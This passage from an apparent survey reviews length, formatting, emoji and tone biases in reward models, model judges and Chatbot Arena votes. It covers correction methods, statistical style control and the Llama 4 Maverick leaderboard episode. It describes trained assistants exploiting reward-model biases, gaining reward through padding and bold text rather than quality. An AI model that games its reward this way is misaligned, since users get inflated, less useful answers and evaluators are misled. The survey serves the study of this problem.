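reward = Q(x, y) + p(x) · S(x, y)

As in ODIN, Q is the quality score and S is the length score. A third set of parameters computes the weight p(x) from the prompt x alone. Ideally, p(x) would be near zero for the question about the boiling point of water and larger for the jump-start question. With this method, accuracy on WebGPT was 63.2%, slightly above the standard model's, and the correlation with length fell from 0.51 to about zero. The reward model's preference matched the rater's in 69.5% of cases where the rater chose the longer answer and 53.5% of cases where the rater chose the shorter one.

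The researchers also tested whether the reward depended more on length in topics where people's ratings did. They took pairs of answers to questions from forums on academia, cooking, baking and legal advice, lengthened one answer in each pair, shortened the other, and measured how much accuracy changed. Their reward model matched the differences between topics more closely than the standard model or ODIN did.

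The method may not always improve on an uncorrected reward model. When Bu and colleagues repeated the test with Llama-3-8B and Vicuna-13B, their method was more accurate than the other corrections but slightly less accurate than no correction. They also sorted questions only by whether raters had chosen the longer answer, which is a rough guide to whether the question needed one. A rater may choose a longer answer to a simple question because only that answer contains the correct fact.

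Some recent reward models may already overcorrect for length. *One Bias After Another* found this in models trained to eliminate length bias. It may help explain why newer reward models in the same paper did better on maths when the correct solution was concise.

### Votes for the shorter, plainer answer

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, try to correct for seven features at once that a reward model may favour: length, unnecessary detail, formatting, emojis and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging and sycophancy. Their method edits only the weights in the reward model's last layer and leaves its internal features unchanged.

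For each trait, they first train a small network to recognize it, using both natural differences between answers and rewrites that deliberately add or remove the trait. They then calculate C, the direction in the reward model's features that varies with the trait, and change the final weights w to

w′ = w − λ · (w · C / C · C) · C

At λ = 1, the edited score no longer depends linearly on the trait, and above 1 it penalizes the trait. Suppose, for simplicity, that the weights are 1 for content and 0.5 for length, and that C lies purely along length. Then the weights become 1 and 0 at λ = 1, and 1 and −0.5 at λ = 2. In a real model the directions overlap, so removing length also removes some information about content. For each trait, the researchers therefore choose the λ that changes the scores most while lowering accuracy on ordinary preference pairs by no more than two percentage points.

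The method then selects up to four edits for each new set of answers. It ranks the traits by how closely the scores follow them and by how much each edit would change the scores, without using data on which answers people preferred. For one Skywork reward model, length ranked first on one test and sycophancy on another.

Liu and colleagues built one of the tests, Arena-StyleConflict, from public Chatbot Arena votes on English questions that did not involve code. They kept 1,000 pairs of answers in which the voter preferred one answer even though the other was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. They then counted how often each reward model agreed with the voter.

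| Reward model | Before editing | After editing |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 22.9% | 39.7% |
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | 36.2% | 43.6% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 20.3% | 56.1% |
| InternLM2-7B | 50.7% | 69.6% |
| GRM-Llama3.1-8B | 34.1% | 45.2% |
| Average | 32.8% | 50.8% |

Before editing, four of the five models scored the longer answer higher in roughly two thirds to four fifths of pairs. The Skywork model scored low even though a larger model from the same family did better with concise maths solutions, so that strength may not carry over to open-ended questions.

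The test cannot show how far a reward model's preference exceeds people's. It contains only votes for the shorter answer, so a rule that always picked the shorter one would score 100%. A reward model that perfectly predicted what most visitors prefer could still score low, because some of these votes will be minority opinions or mistakes. A matching set of votes for the longer, more formatted answer would show how much accuracy the edits lose on those votes. Without one, the main safeguard is the two-point limit on lost accuracy. Scores on the other two benchmarks also rose, from 67.0% to 73.9% on JudgeBiasBench and from 52.5% to 60.8% on RM-Bench-Hard, but the right answer on RM-Bench-Hard also always has the plainer style.

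### Did the shorter answers get worse?

Three of the projects also trained some assistants with the standard reward and others with the corrected one, and had model judges rate the results. The length changes in the table are relative to the standard reward.

| Project and assistant | Correction | Change in length | Judged quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | Fitted curve | −31% | Win rate rose from 61.7% to 67.3% |
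| Zhao and colleagues, Gemma2-9B | Fitted curve | −29% | Win rate rose from 59.8% to 61.6% |
| Kim and colleagues, OpenLLaMA-3B | Rewritten pairs | −45% | Win rate rose from 28.5% to 32.6% |
| Liu and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | Several edits | −14% | Score out of 10 rose from 4.29 to 4.53 |
| Liu and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B | Several edits | −8% | Score out of 10 went from 4.02 to 4.01 |

In all five runs, answers became shorter without being judged worse. The win rates compare each assistant with a fixed opponent (the starting model for Zhao and colleagues, Llama-2-7B-chat for Kim and colleagues) and are not adjusted for length. GPT-4 tends to favour longer answers, so its preference for the shorter ones in Zhao and colleagues' runs is fairly strong evidence that the lost text had little value. Kim and colleagues' result is harder to interpret, because it is unclear how a reward model whose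 benchmark accuracy is close to guessing could train a better assistant. Their experiment would be worth repeating with a stronger reward model.

The experiment of Bu and colleagues gave more mixed results. Their assistant averaged 198 tokens before preference training and 261 after training with the standard reward. GPT-4o compared the corrected versions with that 261-token version:

| Correction | Mean tokens | Won | Tied | Lost |
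|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs balanced by length | 125 | 25% | 30% | 45% |
| ODIN | 206 | 28% | 41% | 31% |
| Weight adjusted to the question | 228 | 37% | 35% | 28% |

Balancing the pairs made answers much shorter than they had been before preference training and lowered their quality. Overall, ODIN won about as many comparisons with the standard version as it lost. On questions where raters had chosen the longer answer, it lost 40% and won 26%, but it did better than the standard version on the rest. GPT-4o's bias toward longer answers may explain some of these losses. Adjusting the weight to the question kept about half of the added length and gave the best results, so some of what training had added was apparently useful on these questions.

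These runs also help trace length back to raters, because people provided WebGPT's labels and only the reward differed between runs. Answers grew by 63 tokens with the standard reward and by eight with ODIN's, so most of the growth depended on the part of the reward that followed length. Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern with Qwen3-4B. Its answers grew from 274 words to 331 with the original reward, but only to 285 with the edited one. Their edits changed several traits at once, so that difference is not due to length alone.

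The quality scores in that experiment came from Claude Sonnet 5. In another study of model judges, an earlier Claude model preferred concise answers, so the improvement from 4.29 to 4.53 may partly reflect a similar preference. People judged the answers only in the *ODIN* study, where eight college students compared its assistants with ones trained using the per-token penalty. The researchers matched the assistants for average length, at about 220, 238 and 265 tokens, so neither could win just by writing more. The students preferred ODIN's answers at all three lengths, and by a wider margin as the answers got longer.

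## Lists, bold text and emojis in preference training

*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) traced features such as lists and bold text from people's choices to the reward model and then to the trained assistant. Earlier research had paid much less attention to formatting than to length. The models studied date from 2023 and 2024, so the figures describe an earlier generation, and some later model judges behave differently. Assistants usually produce lists and bold text using Markdown, a simple notation in which asterisks around a phrase make it bold and a hyphen or number at the start of a line makes a list item.

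### Formatting in preferred and rejected answers

Besides length, the study covered six features: bold text, lists, exclamation marks, links, emojis and affirmative openings such as "Sure". It counted how often each appeared in preferred and in rejected answers. The human preferences came from about 50,000 votes by visitors to Chatbot Arena. GPT-4's came from about 170,000 comparisons in AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which GPT-4 judges each model's answers against those of a fixed baseline model.

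| Feature | People: preferred | People: rejected | GPT-4: preferred | GPT-4: rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 7.6% | 4.5% | 42.8% | 16.8% |
| List | 38.8% | 31.7% | 61.7% | 50.0% |
| Exclamation mark | 18.5% | 15.8% | 23.3% | 21.8% |
| Affirmative opening | 7.3% | 6.5% | 10.1% | 9.1% |
| Link | 1.2% | 1.1% | 1.6% | 1.3% |
| Emoji | 0.7% | 0.6% | 2.0% | 1.4% |

These shares give a minimum for how often formatted answers beat plain ones. In the human votes, answers with bold text won 7.6 / (7.6 + 4.5), or about 63%, of their comparisons. Pairs in which both answers had bold text add one win and one loss each, which pulls the rate toward 50%, so bold answers won at least 63% of comparisons against answers without it. The same calculation gives 55% for lists. For GPT-4, it gives 72% for bold text and 55% for lists.

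Zhang and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 has the same preferences as people, though usually stronger, and that only GPT-4 prefers answers with emojis and links. The difference between GPT-4 and people is clear for bold text but less clear for emojis and links, which people also slightly preferred. Emojis and links were so rare in the human data that this slight preference is based on only 50 or 60 answers, and it is close to what chance could produce.

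The votes alone don't show that people chose an answer for its formatting, because a better model may also use more bold text and win because of its content (see the next section). The judge's instructions may also affect how strongly it favours formatting. In UltraFeedback, another dataset labelled by GPT-4, GPT-4 rated each answer separately for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following, and the answer with the higher average counted as better. Bold text appeared in 3.2% of preferred answers and 2.6% of rejected ones, a much smaller gap than in AlpacaEval.

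### The same answer with and without formatting

To test the effect of formatting, the researchers took answers that had a given feature and made a copy of each with only that feature removed. They made 200 such pairs for each feature and gave them to several reward models and model judges. The table shows how often each model preferred the version with the feature, counting a tie as half a win. A model unaffected by the feature would score about 50%.

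| Model | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation mark | Link | Affirmative opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 80.5% | 87.3% | 88.8% |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.3% | 88.8% | 97.3% | 77.8% | 75.0% | 85.0% |
| Pairwise-model | 97.0% | 93.5% | 70.5% | 64.3% | 84.8% | 47.8% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% | 28.5% | 64.5% | 59.5% |
| ArmoRM | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% | 34.5% | 27.0% | 28.5% |
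| OffsetBias | 77.5% | 84.0% | 28.0% | 38.0% | 62.0% | 30.5% |

All six favoured bold text, but they disagreed about emojis. FsfairX, a standard reward model, scored the version without the emoji higher 85% of the time. OffsetBias is a later version of FsfairX, retrained to correct several other biases, and its preference for lists was stronger than the original's. Zephyr, a model trained with DPO, did not favour bold text at all: its implied reward was higher for the bold version in only 37.5% of pairs. (Its result for lists is uncertain, since the paper gives 50% in one table and 82% in another.)

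The percentages show how often a model favours a feature, but not how strongly. A reward model that gave every answer with bold text a tiny bonus could score close to 100%. The size of the bonus matters for training, because an answer's probability grows exponentially with its reward.

The bonus sometimes outweighed content. One question was about the length of a building's shadow when the sun was 22° above the horizon. GPT-4 preferred a correct answer with rigorous mathematical notation to a simpler correct one, but switched to the simpler answer after the researchers bolded parts of it. The researchers chose this example as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such reversals happen.

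People did not judge these pairs, and the closest human comparison is in *Judging the Judges*, which presented the same content in Markdown and in plain prose. Two people compared 30 pairs and chose the Markdown version 57% of the time on average. On the same pairs, GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time, and the two Gemini models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 chose it between 73% and 97% of the time. The paper takes this as confirmation that those four judges are biased and that the Markdown was not simply easier to read. That seems right for the judges near 97%. But with only 60 human judgements, people's true rate could be anywhere from about 45% to 70%, so the test can't show whether people favour Markdown.

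A 2024 study by Guiming Hardy Chen and colleagues, cited in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), found that rich formatting swayed both human and model judges.

### How few biased pairs it takes

Zhang's group then tested how much biased data a reward model needs to learn a preference for formatting. They started with 71,600 pairs from UltraFeedback, after removing every pair in which an answer had the feature being tested. Then they added pairs whose two answers differed only in that the preferred one had bold text or a list. They trained a reward model based on Llama-3-8B on each mixture and ran the with-and-without test again.

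| Pairs added | Share of the original data | Prefers bold | Prefers lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| About 100 | 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| About 250 | 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| About 500 | 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| About 1,000 | 1.40% | not reported | 79.5% |

Each row describes separate reward models for bold text and for lists. With 200 test pairs, the margin of error is up to seven percentage points, so the starting figure for bold text is barely distinguishable from chance. The larger changes far exceed that margin. Training on about 100 pairs was enough to produce a clear preference for lists, and 500 produced a strong preference for bold text.

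Ordinary preference data can contain a bigger imbalance than this. In the Arena votes, 7.6% of winning answers and 4.5% of losing ones used bold text. Pairs in which only the winner used it therefore outnumbered pairs in which only the loser did by about 3% of the whole dataset, more than four times the largest share of bold pairs in the table. For lists, the surplus was about 7%. The comparison is rough, because the added pairs differed only in formatting and always favoured it, while real pairs also differ in content and many votes go to the less formatted answer.

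The researchers also trained a reward model on the unmodified UltraFeedback dataset. It preferred bold text in 89.0% of test pairs and lists in 92.5%. GPT-4's labels for this dataset had favoured each feature only moderately, so the reward model exaggerated the preference, much as Singhal and colleagues' reward model exaggerated raters' preference for length.

Deleting every pair with bold text or a list brought both figures close to 50%, but it also removed 57% of the data. Accuracy on the harder chat questions in RewardBench fell from 71.4% to 64.4%. The researchers had more success with ODIN's method of splitting the score in two, this time separating quality from formatting. Bold text was so rare that many training batches contained none, which made its correlation with the reward unstable, so they grouped the pairs that contained it and skipped the correction for the rest. The resulting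 reward model preferred bold text 50.5% of the time and lists 53.0%, with 72.8% accuracy on the same chat questions. Accuracy on reasoning also rose, from 85.1% to 89.7%.

### From the reward to the answers

A biased reward can change what users see even without further training. In best-of-n sampling, a model writes n answers to a prompt and a reward model picks the one it scores highest. Zhang and colleagues used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Meta's chat version of the model, and a reward model trained with both kinds of added pairs. As n increased, the share of chosen answers with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%.

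That is a modest change for a reward model that scored the bold answer higher in 83% of test pairs. If every prompt had a 42.8% chance of producing bold text and the reward model always selected a bold answer when one was available, sampling two answers would raise the share of bold answers to 67%. Other qualities probably affected the score more than formatting did. The prompt may also largely determine the format, which would make the candidates for each prompt look much alike.

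Training changed the answers much more. For these runs, the researchers chose a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B that used very little bold text. They trained it in three ways with the same biased reward model:

- In offline DPO, the starting model wrote five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts, and training used the best and worst of each five.
- In iterative DPO, they split the prompts into three rounds, and the newly trained model wrote the answers for the next round.
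- In PPO, the model kept writing new answers throughout training.

The table also includes two models from earlier projects, which had the same starting point but used reward models without the added pairs. Some members of Zhang's group had also worked on one of these models, RLHFlow. The win rates come from AlpacaEval and are adjusted for length. GSM8K tests school-level maths.

| Model | Answers with bold | Answers with lists | Win rate | GSM8K |
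|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% | 76.9% |
| Offline DPO, biased reward | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% | 79.4% |
| PPO, biased reward | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% | 73.6% |
| Iterative DPO, biased reward | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% | 80.5% |
| RLHFlow iterative DPO, no added pairs | 41.5% | 48.7% | 31.3% | 82.1% |
| OpenRLHF PPO, no added pairs | 7.9% | 57.4% | 33.4% | 74.1% |

Nobody had deliberately biased the reward models in the last two rows, yet ordinary preference training still raised bold text from almost nothing to 41.5% of answers in one case and doubled the share of answers with lists in the other. Lists were already in 27% of answers after fine-tuning, before preference training began.

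Iterative DPO amplified formatting more than offline DPO, partly because bold text was rare at the start. Only about one answer in 270 had it. At that rate, fewer than 2% of prompts would yield an answer with bold text among five, so the reward model could rarely favour one. After a round of training, such answers were more common and appeared in more of the new pairs.

The KL penalty also restarts with each round, because the researchers replaced the reference model with the newly trained one. If the reward stays the same and each round reaches its optimum, then after k rounds

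π_k(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(k · r(x, y) / β)

Three rounds would therefore have the same effect as one round with a third of the penalty. Real training stops short of the optimum, but repeated rounds still let the model drift further from where it started.

Released models from the period used even more formatting. Google's Gemma-2-9B-it used bold text in 87% of its AlpacaEval answers, and two versions with further preference training used it in 91% and 96%. Emojis appeared in 6.0% of the original model's answers, but that share fell to 4.1% in the first of these versions and rose to 8.9% in the second.

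### Why formatting is easier to learn than quality

Zhang's group argue that a model can raise its reward more easily by changing an answer's format than by improving its content. Lists and bold text, like length, are easy for a reward model to detect. The assistant can use them in almost any answer, and it needs no new knowledge to put a phrase in bold.

Repetition across subjects also strengthens a formatting preference. If raters favour lists in both cooking and law, pairs from both subjects push the reward model in the same direction, and it then favours lists in subjects that the data never covered. By contrast, a pair that corrects a mistake about eggs doesn't help the reward model judge answers about contracts.

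The runs above fit this argument. Iterative DPO increased bold text roughly seventyfold, but GSM8K scores rose by less than four points, and scores on a harder maths test and a programming test changed by less than one point. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since most of the training prompts were not about maths or programming. Formatting may also explain some of the higher win rate, because the judge was a version of GPT-4 and the adjustment covers only length.

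### Formats that nobody compared

Assistants can also pick up a format that no rater preferred. In *Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Shi and colleagues report that RLHF in commercial products tended to make models favour one format whatever the user asked for. By "format" they mean a type of document, such as an advertisement, poem or technical article, rather than Markdown.

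They trace the problem to the Bradley-Terry formula. Adding the same number to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves all the predicted choices unchanged, so training doesn't determine that number. Suppose every answer to a request for an advertisement is an advertisement, and every answer to a request for an article is an article. Raters then never compare an advertisement with an article, but the reward model may still give articles higher scores on average. During preference training, the assistant will sometimes write an article when the user wanted an advertisement, and the reward model may score it above a proper advertisement.

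In one example, the user asked for an advertising phrase about healthy eating. A standard reward model scored a technical article at −3.01 and an advertisement at −3.15, which amounts to predicting that raters would choose the article about 53% of the time. The ranking also depended on the request. When another user asked for a journal entry about the stars, the same model ranked the technical article last of five formats.

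Wang and colleagues correct for this by predicting the average score, C, from the prompt alone. During training they penalize the distance between C and each answer's score, and afterwards they subtract C from the reward. The subtraction brings the average scores for different kinds of request closer together. It shifts every answer to a given prompt by the same amount, so any change in how those answers rank must come from training with the added penalty. The researchers suggest that predicting C first lets training focus on the differences between the two answers. The corrected reward model scored the advertisement 1.57 points above the article.

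The results for trained assistants were mixed. The researchers trained Llama-2-7B with PPO and tested it on MT-Bench, a set of conversations scored out of 10. The model scored 3.09 with the standard reward, 2.98 with the correction, and 3.67 with a version that also corrected for length. None of the benchmarks measured how often the assistant still wrote in the wrong format, which was the original complaint.

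### When formatting helps a reader

Formatting is useful when it makes an answer easier to follow. Someone connecting jump leads to a car battery can follow numbered steps more easily than a paragraph, because the order matters and they will keep looking away from the screen. But formatting can also affect a rating when it adds nothing. In one AlpacaEval example, two models had to choose a category for a news headline. Both answered "Arts & Culture", and GPT-4 preferred the answer in bold.

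Recent methods for correcting reward models don't make this distinction. *SteerRM* (2026) measures the difference in score between Markdown and plain versions of the same answer:

Δ(x) = r(x, Markdown version) − r(x, plain version)

It then reduces this gap, without retraining, by suppressing the reward model's internal features that respond to Markdown. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts bold markers, exclamation marks and paragraph breaks, and also treats a preference for them as a bias. Both approaches suit the headline example, but in the car battery example a positive gap may reflect what a reader wants. A better correction might adjust to the question, as Bu and colleagues' correction for length does.

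Asking raters to compare answers is a poor way to find out which formatting is useful, because a rater can prefer a tidy answer without having tried to use it. A more direct test would give people the same instructions with and without numbered steps and measure how quickly and accurately they followed them. If the numbered steps didn't help but raters still preferred them in most comparisons, the preference would be for appearance alone.

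## Style effects in Chatbot Arena votes

Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors put their own questions to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer. The research group LMSYS launched it in 2023, and the company Arena, formerly LMArena, now runs it. In the votes that Zhang and colleagues studied, answers with bold text won at least 63% of their comparisons with answers that had none, either because voters liked bold text or because better models used more of it. Since 2024 the site's operators have tried to separate the effects of style and model quality statistically.

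### From votes to scores

According to *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the site draws the two models at random and reveals their names only after the vote. The operators then rank the models with the Bradley-Terry formula. Reward models use the same formula to score single answers, but here each score measures a model's strength. The operators fit the scores to the recorded votes with logistic regression and report them on the scale used for chess ratings, where a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1 and a lead of 50 points means winning about 57% of the time.

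### Adding style to the regression

A model can earn a high score by being accurate or by writing long, tidy answers that voters like. In August 2024 LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced "style control", which adds four features of the answers to the same regression:

P(A beats B) = logistic(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

Here β_A and β_B are the strengths of the two models, and logistic(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)) turns the total into a probability. The four z values measure A's lead over B in tokens, list items, headings and bold phrases, and each γ is the weight that voters appear to give that lead. For every feature, the lead is

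(A's count − B's count) / (A's count + B's count)

which LMSYS then normalizes to put the four features on a common scale. Dividing by the sum makes the gap proportional. Twenty extra tokens hardly matter between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, where the lead is 0.02, but they matter a good deal between answers of 20 and 40, where it is 0.33.

Every model has its own strength in the formula, so the γ values depend on how the same match-up turns out when the style differs. If one model beats another more often on the prompts where its answer is the longer of the two, length gets a positive coefficient. LMSYS fitted the regression with all four features, with formatting alone and with length alone:

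| Features included | Length | List items | Headings | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Suppose a visitor asks how to descale a kettle. Answer A has 400 tokens, six list items and three bold phrases. Answer B has 200 tokens, two list items and one bold phrase. Neither has headings. As a share of the two answers' total, A's lead is 0.33 in length and 0.5 in both list items and bold phrases. Assume, for simplicity, that each of these leads equals one unit after normalization. The style terms add up to 0.249 + 0.031 + 0.019 = 0.299. If the two models are equally strong, A should win 57% of the votes, and its length alone would give it 56%. If B's model is 50 points stronger, A would win only 43% of the votes without its style advantage and about half with it.

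Of the style features, length has the largest effect on votes. The formatting coefficients shrink when length is added to the regression, and the one for lists falls from 0.111 to 0.031. Answers with lists tend to be longer, so without length in the regression, the list coefficient includes some of the effect of length.

The coefficient for bold text is so small that a lead of two units would raise the chance of winning an even match from 50% to only about 51%. Most of the 63% in Zhang and colleagues' sample therefore probably came from the stronger models and longer answers that bold text accompanied. The two analyses used different samples of votes and measured bold text differently, so the comparison is loose. If it holds, voters had little preference for bold text itself. By contrast, GPT-4 and most of the reward models in Zhang and colleagues' study strongly preferred the bold version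 of an otherwise identical answer.

### The models that rose and fell

Style control changed the 2024 rankings considerably, though not at the top. These are some of the overall ranks before and after (tied models share a rank):

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
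| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

The two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, had ranked level with much larger models but fell well behind them. LMSYS also said Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, but it stayed sixth in the overall table. On a subset of harder prompts, Llama 3.1 405B rose from fourth to third, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to a tie for first, and GPT-4o-mini fell from fourth to eleventh.

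GPT-4o-mini's high rank had puzzled many people. Nathan Lambert read through its published battles with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena*, an article in his newsletter Interconnects, he reported that GPT-4o-mini had a distinctive style, full of lists and line breaks, but also that Claude refused slightly too many requests. Refusals can lose votes regardless of formatting. LMSYS mentioned words associated with refusal as a feature it could add, but the published regression did not include them.

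Votes on newer models by a different group of users show a similar pattern. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a ranking built from votes by users of the company's chat application, who occasionally compared their current model's reply with another model's. Answers 2,000 tokens shorter than their rival won 20% of the time, and those 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. These rates are not adjusted for differences between the models. When Scale AI controlled for length, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first place to fourth. OpenAI's o3 often returned text without Markdown, and controlling for formatting raised it from ninth to fifth.

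### Length control for a model judge

LMSYS took the idea partly from AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares models with a fixed baseline. A developer could raise a model's win rate there just by making its answers longer. Dubois and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, corrected for this with a logistic regression. According to *RainbowPO* (2024), a paper on preference training that uses the benchmark, the regression predicts GPT-4's choice from the instruction, the model and the difference in length. In outline:

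log-odds of beating the baseline = model term + instruction term + φ · tanh(d / s)

Here d is how many more tokens the model's answer has than the baseline's, s is the standard deviation of d, and φ is the weight on length. Setting d to zero gives the chance that the model would win at equal length, and averaging that chance over all instructions gives the length-controlled win rate. For example, if a model wins 60% of the time with answers one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, and φ is 0.5, the length term is 0.5 × 0.76 = 0.38. Subtracting this from 0.41, the log-odds of a 60% win rate, leaves 0.03, which is a corrected win rate of about 51%.

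AlpacaEval's tanh function flattens out, so a length lead of three standard deviations counts for only about 30% more than a lead of one. The Arena's formula instead divides the lead by the two answers' combined length. The Arena also estimates its coefficients from people's votes, whereas AlpacaEval estimates φ from GPT-4's judgments.

*RainbowPO* reports that correcting AlpacaEval for length raised its rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.93 to 0.98. The Arena had no style control when Dubois and colleagues introduced this correction, so its rankings still reflected any preference its voters had for length. Removing the effect of length from GPT-4's judgements nevertheless brought them closer to those rankings, probably because GPT-4 had rewarded length much more than the voters did.

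However, a better match with the Arena doesn't guarantee a better measure of quality. *Style Outweighs Substance* found that model judges' preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment.

### When the control removes quality

Both corrections remove an association between length and winning, whatever caused it. For example, voters might not care about length but prefer answers with a worked explanation, choosing them over answers without one 60% of the time. Answers with an explanation have 300 tokens and the others have 100. If model T explains its answers on 90% of prompts and model S on 50%, independently of each other, T would win 54% of the votes, entirely because it explains more often.

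The style-controlled ranking would rank the two models equally. Whenever only one answer has an explanation, that answer is also the longer one, so length accounts for the results perfectly and T's real advantage is mistaken for an effect of style.

The error arises when the longer answer within a match-up also tends to be the better one, which is fairly common. Better models writing longer answers on average wouldn't be enough to cause it, because the regression gives each model its own strength. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where working through the steps may make an answer both longer and more accurate. It acknowledged that its analysis was observational and said it hoped to run randomized trials, in which researchers would change only the length or formatting of an answer. Yang and colleagues came close to this when they reversed the lengths of legal documents, although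 their longer versions may also have gained content.

Scale AI added loading time to its regression alongside length and formatting, and found that users preferred answers that took longer to load, even though few people enjoy waiting. The company suggests that users may subconsciously take a delay as a sign of careful thought, but it also allows that something missing from the regression could explain the result. A model that spends longer on a question may give a better answer, in which case controlling for loading time underrates the slower model. Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking fell from second place to seventh under this control. The same doubt applies to length, although a preference for longer answers is more plausible.

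The regression can also overstate a model's strength, because voters may respond to features it omits, and any advantage from those features remains in the model's score.

### Tone, emojis and later changes

In April 2025 the operators added two such features, the number of emojis and the tone of the answer, in a regression described in LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* Gemini 2.0 Flash sorted the answers by tone into five categories, from very negative to very positive. In one example, a user asked which actor owned a Doberman called Kirk. The assistant gave a very positive answer that called the question "delightful", named James Dean, told several anecdotes about the dog and wished the user happy fact-hunting, with emojis throughout.

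Very positive answers won 64% of their battles against neutral ones and 78% against negative ones. Very negative answers beat merely negative ones 65% of the time. Arena suggests that some of these very negative answers were replies to users who had asked the chatbot to insult them for fun. These percentages are not adjusted for differences in the models' strength.

In the full regression, length again had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.238. Positive tones had small positive coefficients, while neutral and negative tones had negative ones. The coefficient for emojis was practically zero, at −0.004, but emojis may still have influenced voters. A classifier that detects excitement and cheerfulness tends to label answers full of emojis as very positive, so the tone coefficients may include part of the emojis' effect.

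The effects of style seem to have lasted. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which covers votes from April to July 2025, found the style coefficients fairly stable over time. In August 2025, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the operators made the ordinary Bradley-Terry ranking the default for search because they had noticed that style had different effects when chatbots searched the web. This exception suggests that style control was by then the default for ordinary chat.

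Arena still used style control in 2026, and it has extended the same regression to other biases. Since March 2026 it has turned a tenth of ordinary one-to-one chats into battles partway through. Voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage when a model from the same company had written the earlier answers. In May 2026 Arena added a term to the regression for each of these effects. Two months later it introduced another ranking. According to Arena's *Product Changelog*, the answers in this ranking are judged by reward models built from millions of users' preferences. Unless Arena corrects these reward models for style, they could exaggerate voters' preference for length, as the reward model trained on WebGPT did with its raters' preference.

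### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a mid-sized model that anyone can download, in April 2025. It quickly took second place on the Arena, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta's announcement attributed the score of 1417 to "an experimental chat version". Heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the model's name on the Arena also included "Experimental", but that nothing there indicated that the result did not apply to the downloadable version.

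Two days after the release, LMArena responded to the complaints in a statement quoted by Willison (2025). It said Meta should have made clear that the model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena promised to change its policies and to test the downloadable version, and it published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles. A Meta spokesperson told The Verge (*Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks*, 2025) that the model was "a chat optimized version we experimented with that also performs well on LMArena". Meta did not explain what it had changed.

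The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the experimental version of Llama 4 consistently wrote longer, more heavily formatted answers and used frequent emoticons. Users noticed that the released version lacked this expressive, emoji-filled style, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. A reviewer who read the published battles for Beebom's *Meta Under Fire for Manipulating Llama 4 Benchmark* was baffled that voters kept preferring answers the reviewer found far too wordy and often wrong. This is one reader's impression, and no one appears to have counted the errors systematically.

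Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reports that the downloadable version entered the ranking in 32nd place, below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, most of which had been available for some time.

The two versions may have differed in how well they answered as well as in style, so the gap between second and 32nd place doesn't measure the effect of style alone. Some of the experimental version's lead seems to have come from style, since it dropped when LMArena controlled for length, formatting, emojis and tone. A cleaner test would remove the emojis and padding from the experimental version's answers and ask voters to compare the edited answers with the originals.

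Votes can also shape an assistant without anyone training on them. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the Arena before releasing Llama 4, and that the site let some companies disclose only the scores they chose. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputed several of the paper's claims, including its figure for the share of open models on the leaderboard. Picking the highest-scoring of 27 variants inflates the score even if they are all equally good. If each score has a standard error of about 10 points, the highest will be around 20 points too high on average.

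Picking the winning model also selects for whatever style voters like, much as best-of-n sampling selects for whatever a reward model scores highly. Arena's policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, limits the leaderboard to models that are generally available to the public. Companies can still test unreleased models on Arena under code names, and Arena tells visitors in its *FAQ* that their votes can directly influence which of these models move forward.

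## Raters' preference for a confident tone

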